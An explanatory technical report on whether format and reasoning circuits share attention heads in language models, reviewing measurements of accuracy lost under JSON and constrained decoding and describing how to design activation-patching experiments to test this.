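# Testing whether format and reasoning circuits share attention heads and weights in language models

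## The question and the basic tools

A large language model can give the same answer as free prose, a single letter, a rating from 1 to 5, or JSON, a notation of named fields and values that programs can read. For some models, the form affects whether the answer is right, though it should not. One explanation is that the parts of the network that produce the required form overlap with the parts that work out the answer, and impair them. Researchers can test this explanation using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

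Suppose a language model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 19. Without further instructions, the model will typically write that 4 times 12 is 48 and that 48 minus 19 leaves 29 rolls. If the prompt requires a JSON object with the single field "answer", the model has to give the number immediately after the opening brace, field name and colon, without writing out the steps. If it then answers 31, what inside the model could have made this reply wrong when the first was right?

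The JSON reply may simply have left the model no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini fell to 10% accuracy on hard mathematics problems when the interface forced it to reply through a function call, because in practice it filled in the call's arguments without writing any reasoning first. That can happen without any conflict inside the network. But *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also reports losses, mostly smaller, across open-weight models that had to produce reasoning and valid structure in the same output. It reports little or no loss in most recent closed models. The losses in the open-weight models are the ones that might have a cause in the circuitry.

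### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every component in every layer reads from this stream and adds its output back to it.

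Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head performs two separable operations. Its query and key weights determine how much it draws on each position, while its value and output weights determine what it takes from those positions and what it adds to the stream at the current one. At the end of the baker's problem, for example, one head might draw mostly on the token "19" and carry information about it forward. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, without moving it between positions.

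After the last layer, the model converts the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each logit is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as the contributions of every head and every MLP block, plus that of the original token. We can therefore calculate how much a given head raises or lowers the score of "29". However, this sum covers only direct contributions. A head in an early layer also changes what every later layer reads, and this indirect effect can be much larger than the direct one.

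The model produces one token per run, appends it to the text, and runs again, so any working it writes out becomes input to later runs. Once the model has written "48", attention heads in those runs can read it like any other token. In the bare JSON reply, the model has to carry the intermediate result in the residual stream, if it computes that result at all.

### Circuits and activation patching

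A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that causally accounts for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a subgraph of the model's full graph of computations, with components as the nodes and flows of information as the edges. In this report, the format circuit makes the output take a required form, and the reasoning circuit works out the content of the answer.

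Researchers have to find format and reasoning circuits by searching for components that matter on a particular set of prompts, and a model may not have a single reasoning circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and they stress that the circuit found depends on the method. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models, changing only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections but, as far as the researchers' tests could detect, carried out the same computation. An ideal circuit would be necessary (the behaviour degrades without it) and sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour alone), but Barez and colleagues say circuits usually explain 60 to 80% of the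 variation in behaviour.

To learn what an attention head causes, researchers have to intervene on it, because seeing where it attends is not enough. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints that its own correct answer already met. The model then failed some of these problems, and in the failed cases it gave more attention to the constraints. This fits the idea that a format request draws heads away from the problem, but it is also possible that the model went wrong for some other reason and attended to the constraints as a result. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the prediction, and others in which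 the heads with the highest attention weights mattered little.

Activation patching is the standard way of doing so. An activation is the vector that a component produces, or that the residual stream holds, at some point in a run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two landmarks. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris", and its activations are stored. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with its stored output from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. If nothing changes, the information probably travelled by another route. Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool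 in which a user drags an activation from one run into another, and in their demonstration a single patch at layer 20 changes "Rome" to "Paris".

What a patch finds depends on what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with variations on the Colosseum sentence. Patching from an Italian version finds where the model represents the language of the text, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds what selects the attribute to recall. Patching does not detect components that handle only what the two prompts have in common. This selectivity is its advantage over ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value, and so disturbs every kind of information the component carries.

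We can apply the same method to the baker's problem. If we change only the requested format and keep the trays and rolls fixed, patching identifies components that carry the format. If we instead change 19 to 17 and keep the JSON request fixed, it identifies components that carry the quantities. A head that matters in both experiments may be shared by the format and reasoning circuits, but these results alone don't prove it.

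### Four hypotheses about the two circuits

The two circuits might be separate, with some heads computing 29, others placing the braces and quotation marks, and neither group affecting the other. The architecture allows this. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to parts of the residual stream that don't overlap, because a single head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

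On this hypothesis, the wrong JSON answer must have some other source, such as the lack of written working or an error in converting a correct internal result into the required token. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that a conversion error of this kind occurs in models that grade text. Gemma-3-12B, one of their models, rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. By their account, a shared set of components forms the judgement, late branches specific to each format convert it into a token, and the inconsistency arises in those branches. The format components in these models depend on the evaluating components for their input but do not suppress them.

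A second possibility is that the circuits share components without interfering with each other. Models often reuse components across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examines two tasks, one completing a sentence with the right person's name and the other about coloured objects, and finds that their circuits share around 78% of their heads, reflecting a common procedure. Reuse may extend to formatting. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as a sentence approaches its target length. These heads are part of a mechanism that also serves other tasks.

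Sharing could also hurt performance, which is the hypothesis of conflict over shared components. A head's attention weights add up to one, so any attention it gives to the words "reply in JSON" is unavailable for "19". Its output space is also limited. Many researchers think that models pack more features into a space than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and that features stored this way are only nearly independent of one another. A head that has to carry both the required format and the quantities at the same position might therefore carry both badly.

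The last hypothesis is suppression, in which activity in one circuit causes another to contribute less. Here the format circuit would suppress the reasoning circuit. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such a mechanism in heads and MLP neurons that appear to delete information from the residual stream by reading it and writing back its negative. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives a simple example at the output. In sentences where the model should name one person and avoid repeating another, some heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name. The study replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. In the smallest of its three models, that head directed 93% of its attention to the repeated name. So suppression does occur in language models and can help them, but the hypothesis about formats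 requires format heads to lower the contribution of reasoning heads and thereby cause the model to get fewer answers right.

The four hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| Hypothesis | Overlap between the circuits | Reasoning circuit under a JSON request | Effect of interfering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no interaction | Little or none | Works as it does in a free answer | Ablating the format circuit breaks the form and leaves the reasoning as it was |
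| Shared, no conflict | Substantial | Works as it does in a free answer | Ablating the shared heads damages both form and reasoning |
| Shared, in conflict | Substantial | Weaker in the shared heads | Giving the shared heads their activations from a free answer improves the reasoning and harms the form |
| Suppression | Any amount | Weaker, because of signals from format heads | Ablating the suppressing heads strengthens the reasoning, unless they also take part in it |

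Sharing and suppression are independent claims, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Two circuits can share most of their heads without interfering with each other, for example when both need to fetch a word from the prompt. But circuits that share no heads can still interact through the residual stream. A format head in layer 8 might cancel what a reasoning head wrote in layer 6, or change what a reasoning head in layer 12 attends to. Counting shared heads would detect neither effect. A model could also have conflict in one layer and suppression in another.

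Real experiments will rarely match a row of the table exactly. Kadem and Zheng stress that the importance of a component depends on which others are present. If two heads do the same job, for example, removing either one alone has little effect. An ablation that leaves the reasoning intact is therefore weaker evidence for separation than it first appears.

### Which format, and what kind of sharing

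"Format" can mean input format, which is how the problem is written, or output format, which is how the answer must look. To vary the input format, a study could present the baker's problem as a story, as "4 × 12 − 19" or as a line of code, with the answer in the same form each time. If it varies the output format instead, the story stays the same and the reply has to be prose, a letter or JSON. The explanation under test concerns output format, but several of the closest circuit studies vary the input. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), 13 models had a median accuracy of 87.4% on arithmetic in digits and 36.4% on arithmetic in English words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares symbols, code and word problems, and finds a compact core of neurons common to all of them. These results are evidence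 about whether a model has one reasoning circuit or several, but they cannot show how requiring JSON affects the model, since a model that fails on number words may have failed to understand the question.

Circuits can also resemble each other only because their prompts are similar. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) controls for this with a task that presents the same arithmetic expressions but requires no calculation. Output-format experiments need a similar control, because a request for JSON adds tokens to the prompt, and heads can attend to those tokens before the model has written any JSON.

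"Sharing" is also ambiguous. In the coarsest sense, it means that the same head matters to both behaviours. But a head's output is a vector, and two circuits may use different directions within it. Feldhus and colleagues found a single direction in one head of Gemma-3-12B that carried the judgement; pushing the activation along it moved a rating from 3 to 4. Information about the required form could lie along another direction in the same head, in which case the two signals would share the head without mixing.

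For this test, two behaviours share weights if they depend on the same stored parameters, so that changing those parameters to alter one behaviour would also alter the other. Two behaviours can use the same head without sharing weights in this sense. Every task uses all of a head's weights whenever the head runs, but one behaviour may depend mainly on where the head attends and the other on what it writes. Behaviours that use different heads may also share weights. Many recent models, including Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own query weights but use the same key and value weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) deals with this by patching each head's own output, after the shared weights have been applied. This separates the heads' activations cleanly, but two heads that look distinct in such an experiment may still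 depend on the same parameters.

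## What requiring a format does to a model's reasoning

Suppose a model solves 90% of problems like the baker's in free prose and 80% in JSON. Interference between circuits might explain some of the ten-point gap, but there are more ordinary causes. The request for JSON adds text to the prompt. The software that runs the model may forbid any token that would break the format. The format may leave room only for the answer, not the working. The scoring program may miss a correct answer in the JSON, or the reply may hit a length limit before it reaches the answer.

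Researchers can separate the first two causes by running the same problems in three conditions: with free answers, with a format requested in the prompt, and with a format both requested in the prompt and enforced by software. The software usually enforces the format through constrained decoding. It turns the format into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. Before each new token, it finds the tokens that could continue a valid string and masks all the others by setting their logits to minus infinity. If a model gives an opening brace a probability of 0.8 and the word "Sure" 0.2, the mask removes "Sure" and raises the brace to 1. The mask acts after the last layer, so it does not alter the model's computation for that token. It can still change the rest of the reply, because the chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token.

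The total loss is then the sum of two differences:

total loss = (free − asked) + (asked − forced)

The first difference is the request cost and the second is the decoder cost. A conflict between format and reasoning circuits should appear in the request cost, because in that condition the model has to produce the format itself.

### The first measurements and their critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, and in Shuffled Objects it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 74.7% when told only to answer in JSON, but 49.3% when also given a schema, the list of fields that the JSON must contain. Under the same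 three conditions, Llama-3-8B scored 75.1%, 64.7% and 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's score hardly changed.

Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with a JSON schema, but Tam and colleagues also list a 60% parsing failure rate for its JSON on GSM8K, so broken syntax probably accounts for much of the drop. In JSON mode, an interface setting meant to ensure valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every Last Letter reply, so the written reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

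In November 2024, Kurt disputed the whole result in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Last Letter told the model that it must use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields, whereas the prompts for free answers described the expected reply. Kurt also objected to using a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded free answers from Llama-3-8B, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the extracting model and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. When Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, constrained output scored slightly higher than unconstrained output on all of them, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, for example.

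Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed this for Llama-3-8B and then tested GPT-4o-mini with similarly repaired prompts. The formats scored about the same on GSM8K and Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, however, an enforced JSON schema lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.8%, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when the prompt included three worked examples. So bad prompts explain much of the original finding, but not every loss. Losses may also be uncommon. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to compare formats and found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, according to *Capacity, Not Format*.

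### Does the loss come from the prompt or the decoder?

Lee and colleagues varied the prompt and the decoder separately. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The formats for the mathematics problems had a place for reasoning before the answer. Correct answers received credit even if the format was broken.

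Overall, accuracy averaged 61.5% in free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a grammar also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, but accuracy fell slightly. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it even when the prompt only asked for the format. Among the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points.

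Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds and reached the opposite conclusion. Asking for JSON raised two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points, whereas enforcing a grammar lowered the three scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. The table gives both sets of measurements in the same terms, with gains shown as negative numbers.

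| Source and tasks | Model | Request cost (points) | Decoder cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: mathematics, science and logic, four formats | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| | SmolLM3-3B | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.9 | −0.6 |
| Verma: GSM8K, JSON only | Qwen3-8B | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | −5.7 | 4.4 |
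| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 25.3 |

Qwen3-8B is in both halves of the table, which helps locate the disagreement. The two estimates of how much accuracy it loses to the decoder are close. The estimates of how much it loses to the format request differ by more than ten points, most likely because the problems differ in difficulty. Qwen3-8B gets over 90% of GSM8K right, while the tasks that Lee and colleagues chose are harder for it. On MATH-500, the request for JSON format by itself lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points.

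Answer extraction may also explain why asking for JSON seemed to help. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K with three extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. An answer in a named field is easier to find than one in free prose, so a gain of four to six points may not mean better arithmetic. Extraction errors can also make a loss look larger. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with fixed rules and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When a language model judged whether the answers were mathematically equivalent, the loss shrank to 6.6 points.

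The 25 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost to the decoder still need explaining. Lee and colleagues did not test this model, but they saw a similar collapse in GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 59 points on MATH-500 when an XML grammar was enforced. Its replies shrank from between 130 and 200 tokens to between 50 and 90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. The mask seems to have kept the model from working through the problems. Something similar may have happened to Llama, and a quick test would be to compare the lengths of its replies when the format is requested and when it is enforced.

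Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions the mask cannot hurt at all. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and only the final answer is constrained. Write P for the probability that the model produces the correct answer string without a mask, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the total probability it gives to permitted tokens at each step along that string. With the mask, the probability becomes

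P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z can be greater than 1, so the result is at least P. For example, if the only forbidden alternative is "Sure" at the first step, with a probability of 0.2, then Z₁ is 0.8. A correct JSON string that had a probability of 0.6 would then have a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer and that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues counted such answers as right, so the mask had less room to improve scores in their experiments. More importantly, the proof holds the reasoning fixed. When the model writes its reasoning inside the constrained JSON, the mask can change that reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it can then help or hurt. Their result is therefore compatible with a 25-point loss, provided the mask changed what Llama wrote before the answer.

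A researcher can keep the reasoning fixed by leaving the model unconstrained until it has finished. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) did this by waiting for the token that would normally end the reply and only then switching on the grammar. Because the free and formatted answers had the same reasoning, any difference in score came only from extraction.

### Room for written reasoning

A model can write out less of its reasoning even when the format includes a reasoning field. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all pairs. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly in free text, it got about a quarter wrong in the format. This share exceeded 40% where the format had shortened or lengthened the reply most. We cannot tell from this correlation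 whether shorter reasoning caused the errors or whether some other disturbance caused both.

The schema experiments in *Capacity, Not Format* give the most direct evidence on how room for reasoning affects accuracy. On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text, 17.0% when the prompt allowed only an answer field, and 58.7% when one reasoning field was added before the answer. JSON syntax itself therefore didn't lower this model's score, but leaving no room for reasoning lowered it by almost forty points. The other three models lost little under the answer-only instruction, perhaps because they wrote out their steps anyway. Researchers have to read the replies to know how much reasoning a model wrote out.

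The paper's heaviest schema was a different matter. It ran to 1,774 characters and demanded a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, possible pitfalls and a check of each step. To separate the format from the longer instructions, the study included a prose prompt that asked for the same content:

| Model | Short free prompt | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
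| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's result is mostly an artefact of the length limit. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off nearly half of its JSON replies, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than five points below that of its free answers. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely improved the model's accuracy. Its 19-point gap between detailed prose and JSON looks more like interference than any of the other results.

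The paper proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a limited capacity, and that stronger models have more of it to spare. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, requiring JSON changed accuracy by at most four points in either direction. The study tested the idea on 4,772 individual answers to harder problems, using a regression to predict whether each answer was correct from the benchmark, the format, the model's strength and the interaction of format with strength. It measured strength as the model's free-text accuracy on the other hard benchmarks. Stronger models lost less accuracy, and the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.004). However, the answers came from only four models, and the analysis measures capacity only by scores on other tests, so it doesn't identify what the limited capacity is.

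The study classified all 81 cases in which a model solved a problem in free text but failed it in heavy JSON. The model left out part of the reasoning in 30 cases, made an arithmetic error in 22 and took a wrong approach in 21. The other eight were premature answers or nonsense. Omissions made up 20 of Haiku's 35 failures, and truncation may account for many of those. In 12 of its 21 failures, GPT-4o kept the right approach but miscalculated. Those miscalculations are more promising targets for patching than the omissions, because the model wrote its steps and still got a number wrong.

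Letting a model think before it replies removes most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues switched on thinking mode, in which the model writes hidden working before its visible answer, the average loss on reasoning tasks nearly disappeared. The prompt still requested a format, but fewer than 3% of the sentences in the hidden working mentioned it. In *Capacity, Not Format*, extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.7's loss on 133 competition problems from 5.3 points to 2.3, although neither loss was statistically significant. These results fit better with a mechanism that operates while the model writes its reasoning inside the format than with one that the words "reply in JSON" trigger wherever the model reasons. Alternatively, the extra working may simply give the model a chance to correct its mistakes.

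### Missing tool calls that looked like suppression

A failure caused outside the network can look like one circuit suppressing another. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six open-weight models tasks that required outside information. The models could call tools, such as a web search, by writing a special tag. They called a tool in every session when no output format was required, but never when a JSON schema was enforced. Instead, they returned valid JSON with empty fields or invented search results, and some filled in a field stating that a search was needed.

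Li and colleagues traced the request through SGLang, one of the programs that served the models, and found that the grammar made the tool call impossible. In the Qwen models a tool call starts with an angle bracket, and the mask set the logit of that token to minus infinity in all three grammar states they inspected. The model could not have produced the tag even if it had given it a probability of 99%, so the missing tool calls do not show that formatting suppressed the decision to use a tool.

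The mask also explains why the other remedies failed. Neither instructions to use a tool nor an interface setting that requires one made a difference. Fine-tuning on as many as 6,000 examples did not help either, because the mask overwrites the logits that training changes. Running the model twice, first with tools and no schema and then with the schema and no tools, brought tool calls back to 100%. The masked outputs cannot show whether the format request also weakened the models' tendency to call tools. With open weights, a researcher could test this by comparing the tag's logit before the mask with its logit in a run without the format request.

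### Choosing a case to patch

A case is worth patching if the format still lowers accuracy when the decoder is unconstrained and both conditions allow equal room for reasoning. The model needs open weights because patching requires access to activations and because a closed service can change between runs. *Capacity, Not Format* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the heavy schema and later 60% and 63%, and attributes the difference to changes in the service.

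To give the model equal room to reason in both conditions, researchers have to place the reasoning field before the answer, use the same thinking mode setting in both, and set the length limit high enough that almost no reply reaches it. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on GSM8K in free text, where it normally gets about 92%, because thinking mode was on and the limit cut off its replies. Researchers should then compare the lengths of the free and formatted replies and check whether any loss of accuracy remains among pairs of similar length. They can instead remove the working from both conditions, so that the model gives the baker's 29 either as a bare number or as the only value in a JSON object. This makes the runs easier to match, but it restricts the test to problems that the model can solve without writing out any steps.

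Lee and colleagues drew one reply per question with random sampling, so some of the answers that went wrong in the format would also have gone wrong in a second free attempt. It is safer to sample each problem several times and keep the problems that the model nearly always solves in free text and usually fails in the format. Someone should also read the failed replies to check that the answers are wrong and not just hard to extract.

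In one published result, Qwen3-8B with thinking off solved 84.0% of MATH-500 problems in free text. Its accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the prompt asked for JSON, with no grammar enforced. The schema put the reasoning before the answer, and the scoring did not depend on the format. The loss still needs to be checked among replies of equal length.

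## How to set up and score a patching experiment

The experiment is simplest when the model writes no reasoning steps and replies with only the answer, either as a bare number, such as 29, or in a JSON object. The researcher then looks for the attention heads that determine the number and the heads that determine the format.

### The procedure and the score

Suppose the aim is to find heads that carry the quantities. In the clean prompt the baker sells 19 rolls and 29 are left. In the corrupted prompt the baker sells 17 and 31 are left. The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "29" minus the logit of "31" at the point where the model is about to give the number. It should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run. The procedure is then:

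1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output with its stored clean output.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head, then repeat everything for many pairs of prompts and average the results.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 500 pairs would require 512,000 patched runs. To make pairs comparable, researchers usually normalise the result:

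score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The score is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so patching this one head closed half the gap. The patched model now prefers 29 to 31, although its prompt still has the baker selling 17 rolls. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. A negative score means the head's clean output pushed the model further towards 31. The heads' scores don't have to add up to 1, because patching an early head also changes what later heads do.

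Dividing by the gap between the two runs can inflate scores when the gap is small. If the gap is only 0.1, a patch that moves the metric by 0.3 scores 3 and can dominate the average. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) discarded pairs with a gap below 0.5. Feldhus and colleagues skipped pairs with very small gaps and reported the median.

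The token position patched affects what a high score means. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue patched heads at the altered facts or rules to find the heads that read them, and at the token just before a decision to find the heads that make it. In the baker's problem, these positions would be the token "19" and the last token before the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then patching single heads once the important layers are known.

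A high score still needs a control, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used two. The first patched the same heads with activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, to test whether the effect depended on the specific content. The second patched an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The study attributed an effect to the circuit only if the matched patch scored higher than both controls.

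Patching one head at a time can also miss effects that need several heads. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses one mathematical class of hypotheses about how components combine. Under its assumptions, single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of that class for two components, and 71% for five. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring MLP blocks together typically produced a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects. They recommend trying single layers first and treating any result from a group as a result about the whole group.

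### Two contrasts and four prompts

The question about formats requires both of the contrasts described earlier: changing only the numbers to find reasoning components, and changing only the required format to find format components. Two problems and two formats give four prompts, with these correct replies:

| | Reply with a bare number | Reply in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| The baker sells 19 | 29 | {"answer": 29} |
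| The baker sells 17 | 31 | {"answer": 31} |

Pairs within a column differ only in the numbers, and pairs within a row differ only in the format. A diagonal pair, such as "sells 19, reply in JSON" as the clean prompt and "sells 17, reply with a bare number" as the corrupted one, differs in both. If patching a head then changes the reply, the head might carry the quantity, the format or both, so heads would appear shared even if the circuits were separate.

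Some pairs change both the number and the form of the answer in ways that are easy to miss. If the baker in the corrupted prompt sells 50 rolls, the answer is −2, so the reply has to begin with a minus sign. Comparing ordinary prose with the bare JSON object changes more than the format, because the prose reply includes written working. Patching may then pick out heads that read the written "48" instead of heads that respond to the format.

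The metric can also mix the two contrasts. If a format pair is scored by the logit of "{" minus the logit of the answer "29" at the start of the reply, any head that makes the model more confident of 29 lowers the score, so a reasoning head could look like a head that opposes JSON. It is safer to contrast two formats that begin with fixed symbols, such as "{" for JSON and "<" for XML, so that the metric doesn't include the answer's logit.

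Feldhus and colleagues built a version of this design for models that grade text. They posed the same items once as a rating from 1 to 5 and once as a choice between labels, and made a clean and a corrupted version of each. However, they traced both circuits by changing the content rather than the format, and classed a component as formatting if it appeared in only one of the two circuits. Contrasting the formats directly would be a useful check, because a component can be missing from one circuit just by falling slightly below the cut-off for inclusion.

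A researcher can also use the four prompts to measure the same reasoning head under both formats. The head may score 0.5 in both columns and still contribute less under JSON. If the gap between clean and corrupted runs is 4 logits for bare numbers and 2 for JSON, a score of 0.5 means an effect of 2 logits for bare numbers and 1 for JSON. Normalising hides this difference, so a test for interference should also report the raw effects.

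Each pair should also appear in reverse, with 31 as the clean answer and 29 as the corrupted one. Otherwise a head that favours "29" in every context may look like part of the calculation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with questions about which of two animals is bigger. If the data also include questions about which is smaller, a general preference for the more common animal name cancels out on average.

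### Aligning and corrupting the prompts

Patching copies an activation from one token position to the same position in another run, so the tokens in the two prompts have to line up. Replacing 19 with 17 leaves every other token in place, but replacing "reply in JSON" with "reply with a bare number" can shift everything that follows. One solution is to word the two instructions with the same number of tokens.

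Putting the problem before the format instruction makes the activations over the problem identical in both format conditions, because heads never attend to later tokens. The researcher then only has to align what follows the problem. The answers may still fall at different positions, since a bare 29 starts the reply but the 29 in JSON comes after the field name. The researcher should therefore compare a head across formats at positions with the same role, such as "the last token before the number".

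Researchers can corrupt a prompt by swapping key tokens for similar ones or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect at the middle MLP blocks, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped tokens.

They then examined why the methods differed, using 500 sentences in which GPT-2 small should complete "John gave a book to" with the other person's name, Mary. On clean sentences, the heads that copy the name to the output gave Mary 58% of their attention. When the researchers swapped the names, these heads behaved the same way with the roles reversed. When the researchers added noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to Mary and 21% to John. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the copying brought back the full preference for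 Mary after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. It even made one head that helps with this task look harmful, a serious risk when searching for suppression. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever possible. Swapping also suits the format contrast, because changing "JSON" to "XML" gives the model another clear instruction to follow, whereas adding noise to the word may leave it with no format to produce.

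The choice of token to swap also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching found only one of the three main copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three. For the baker's problem, it makes sense to change the number of trays in some pairs and the number of rolls sold in others.

### Logit difference, probability or KL divergence

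Logit difference is useful because it ignores anything that raises both candidates equally. A head that promotes numbers in general adds as much to "31" as to "29", so it leaves the metric unchanged. Logit difference also suits the additive structure of logits, whereas a patch's effect on probability depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

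Probability can also miss heads that lower the right answer's score. Two heads are known to do this in the name task, but Zhang and Nanda found only one of them when they swapped tokens and measured probability. After the swap, the model gave the original name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. They found both heads when they measured logit difference. Researchers looking for format heads that lower the right answer's score should therefore not rely on probability.

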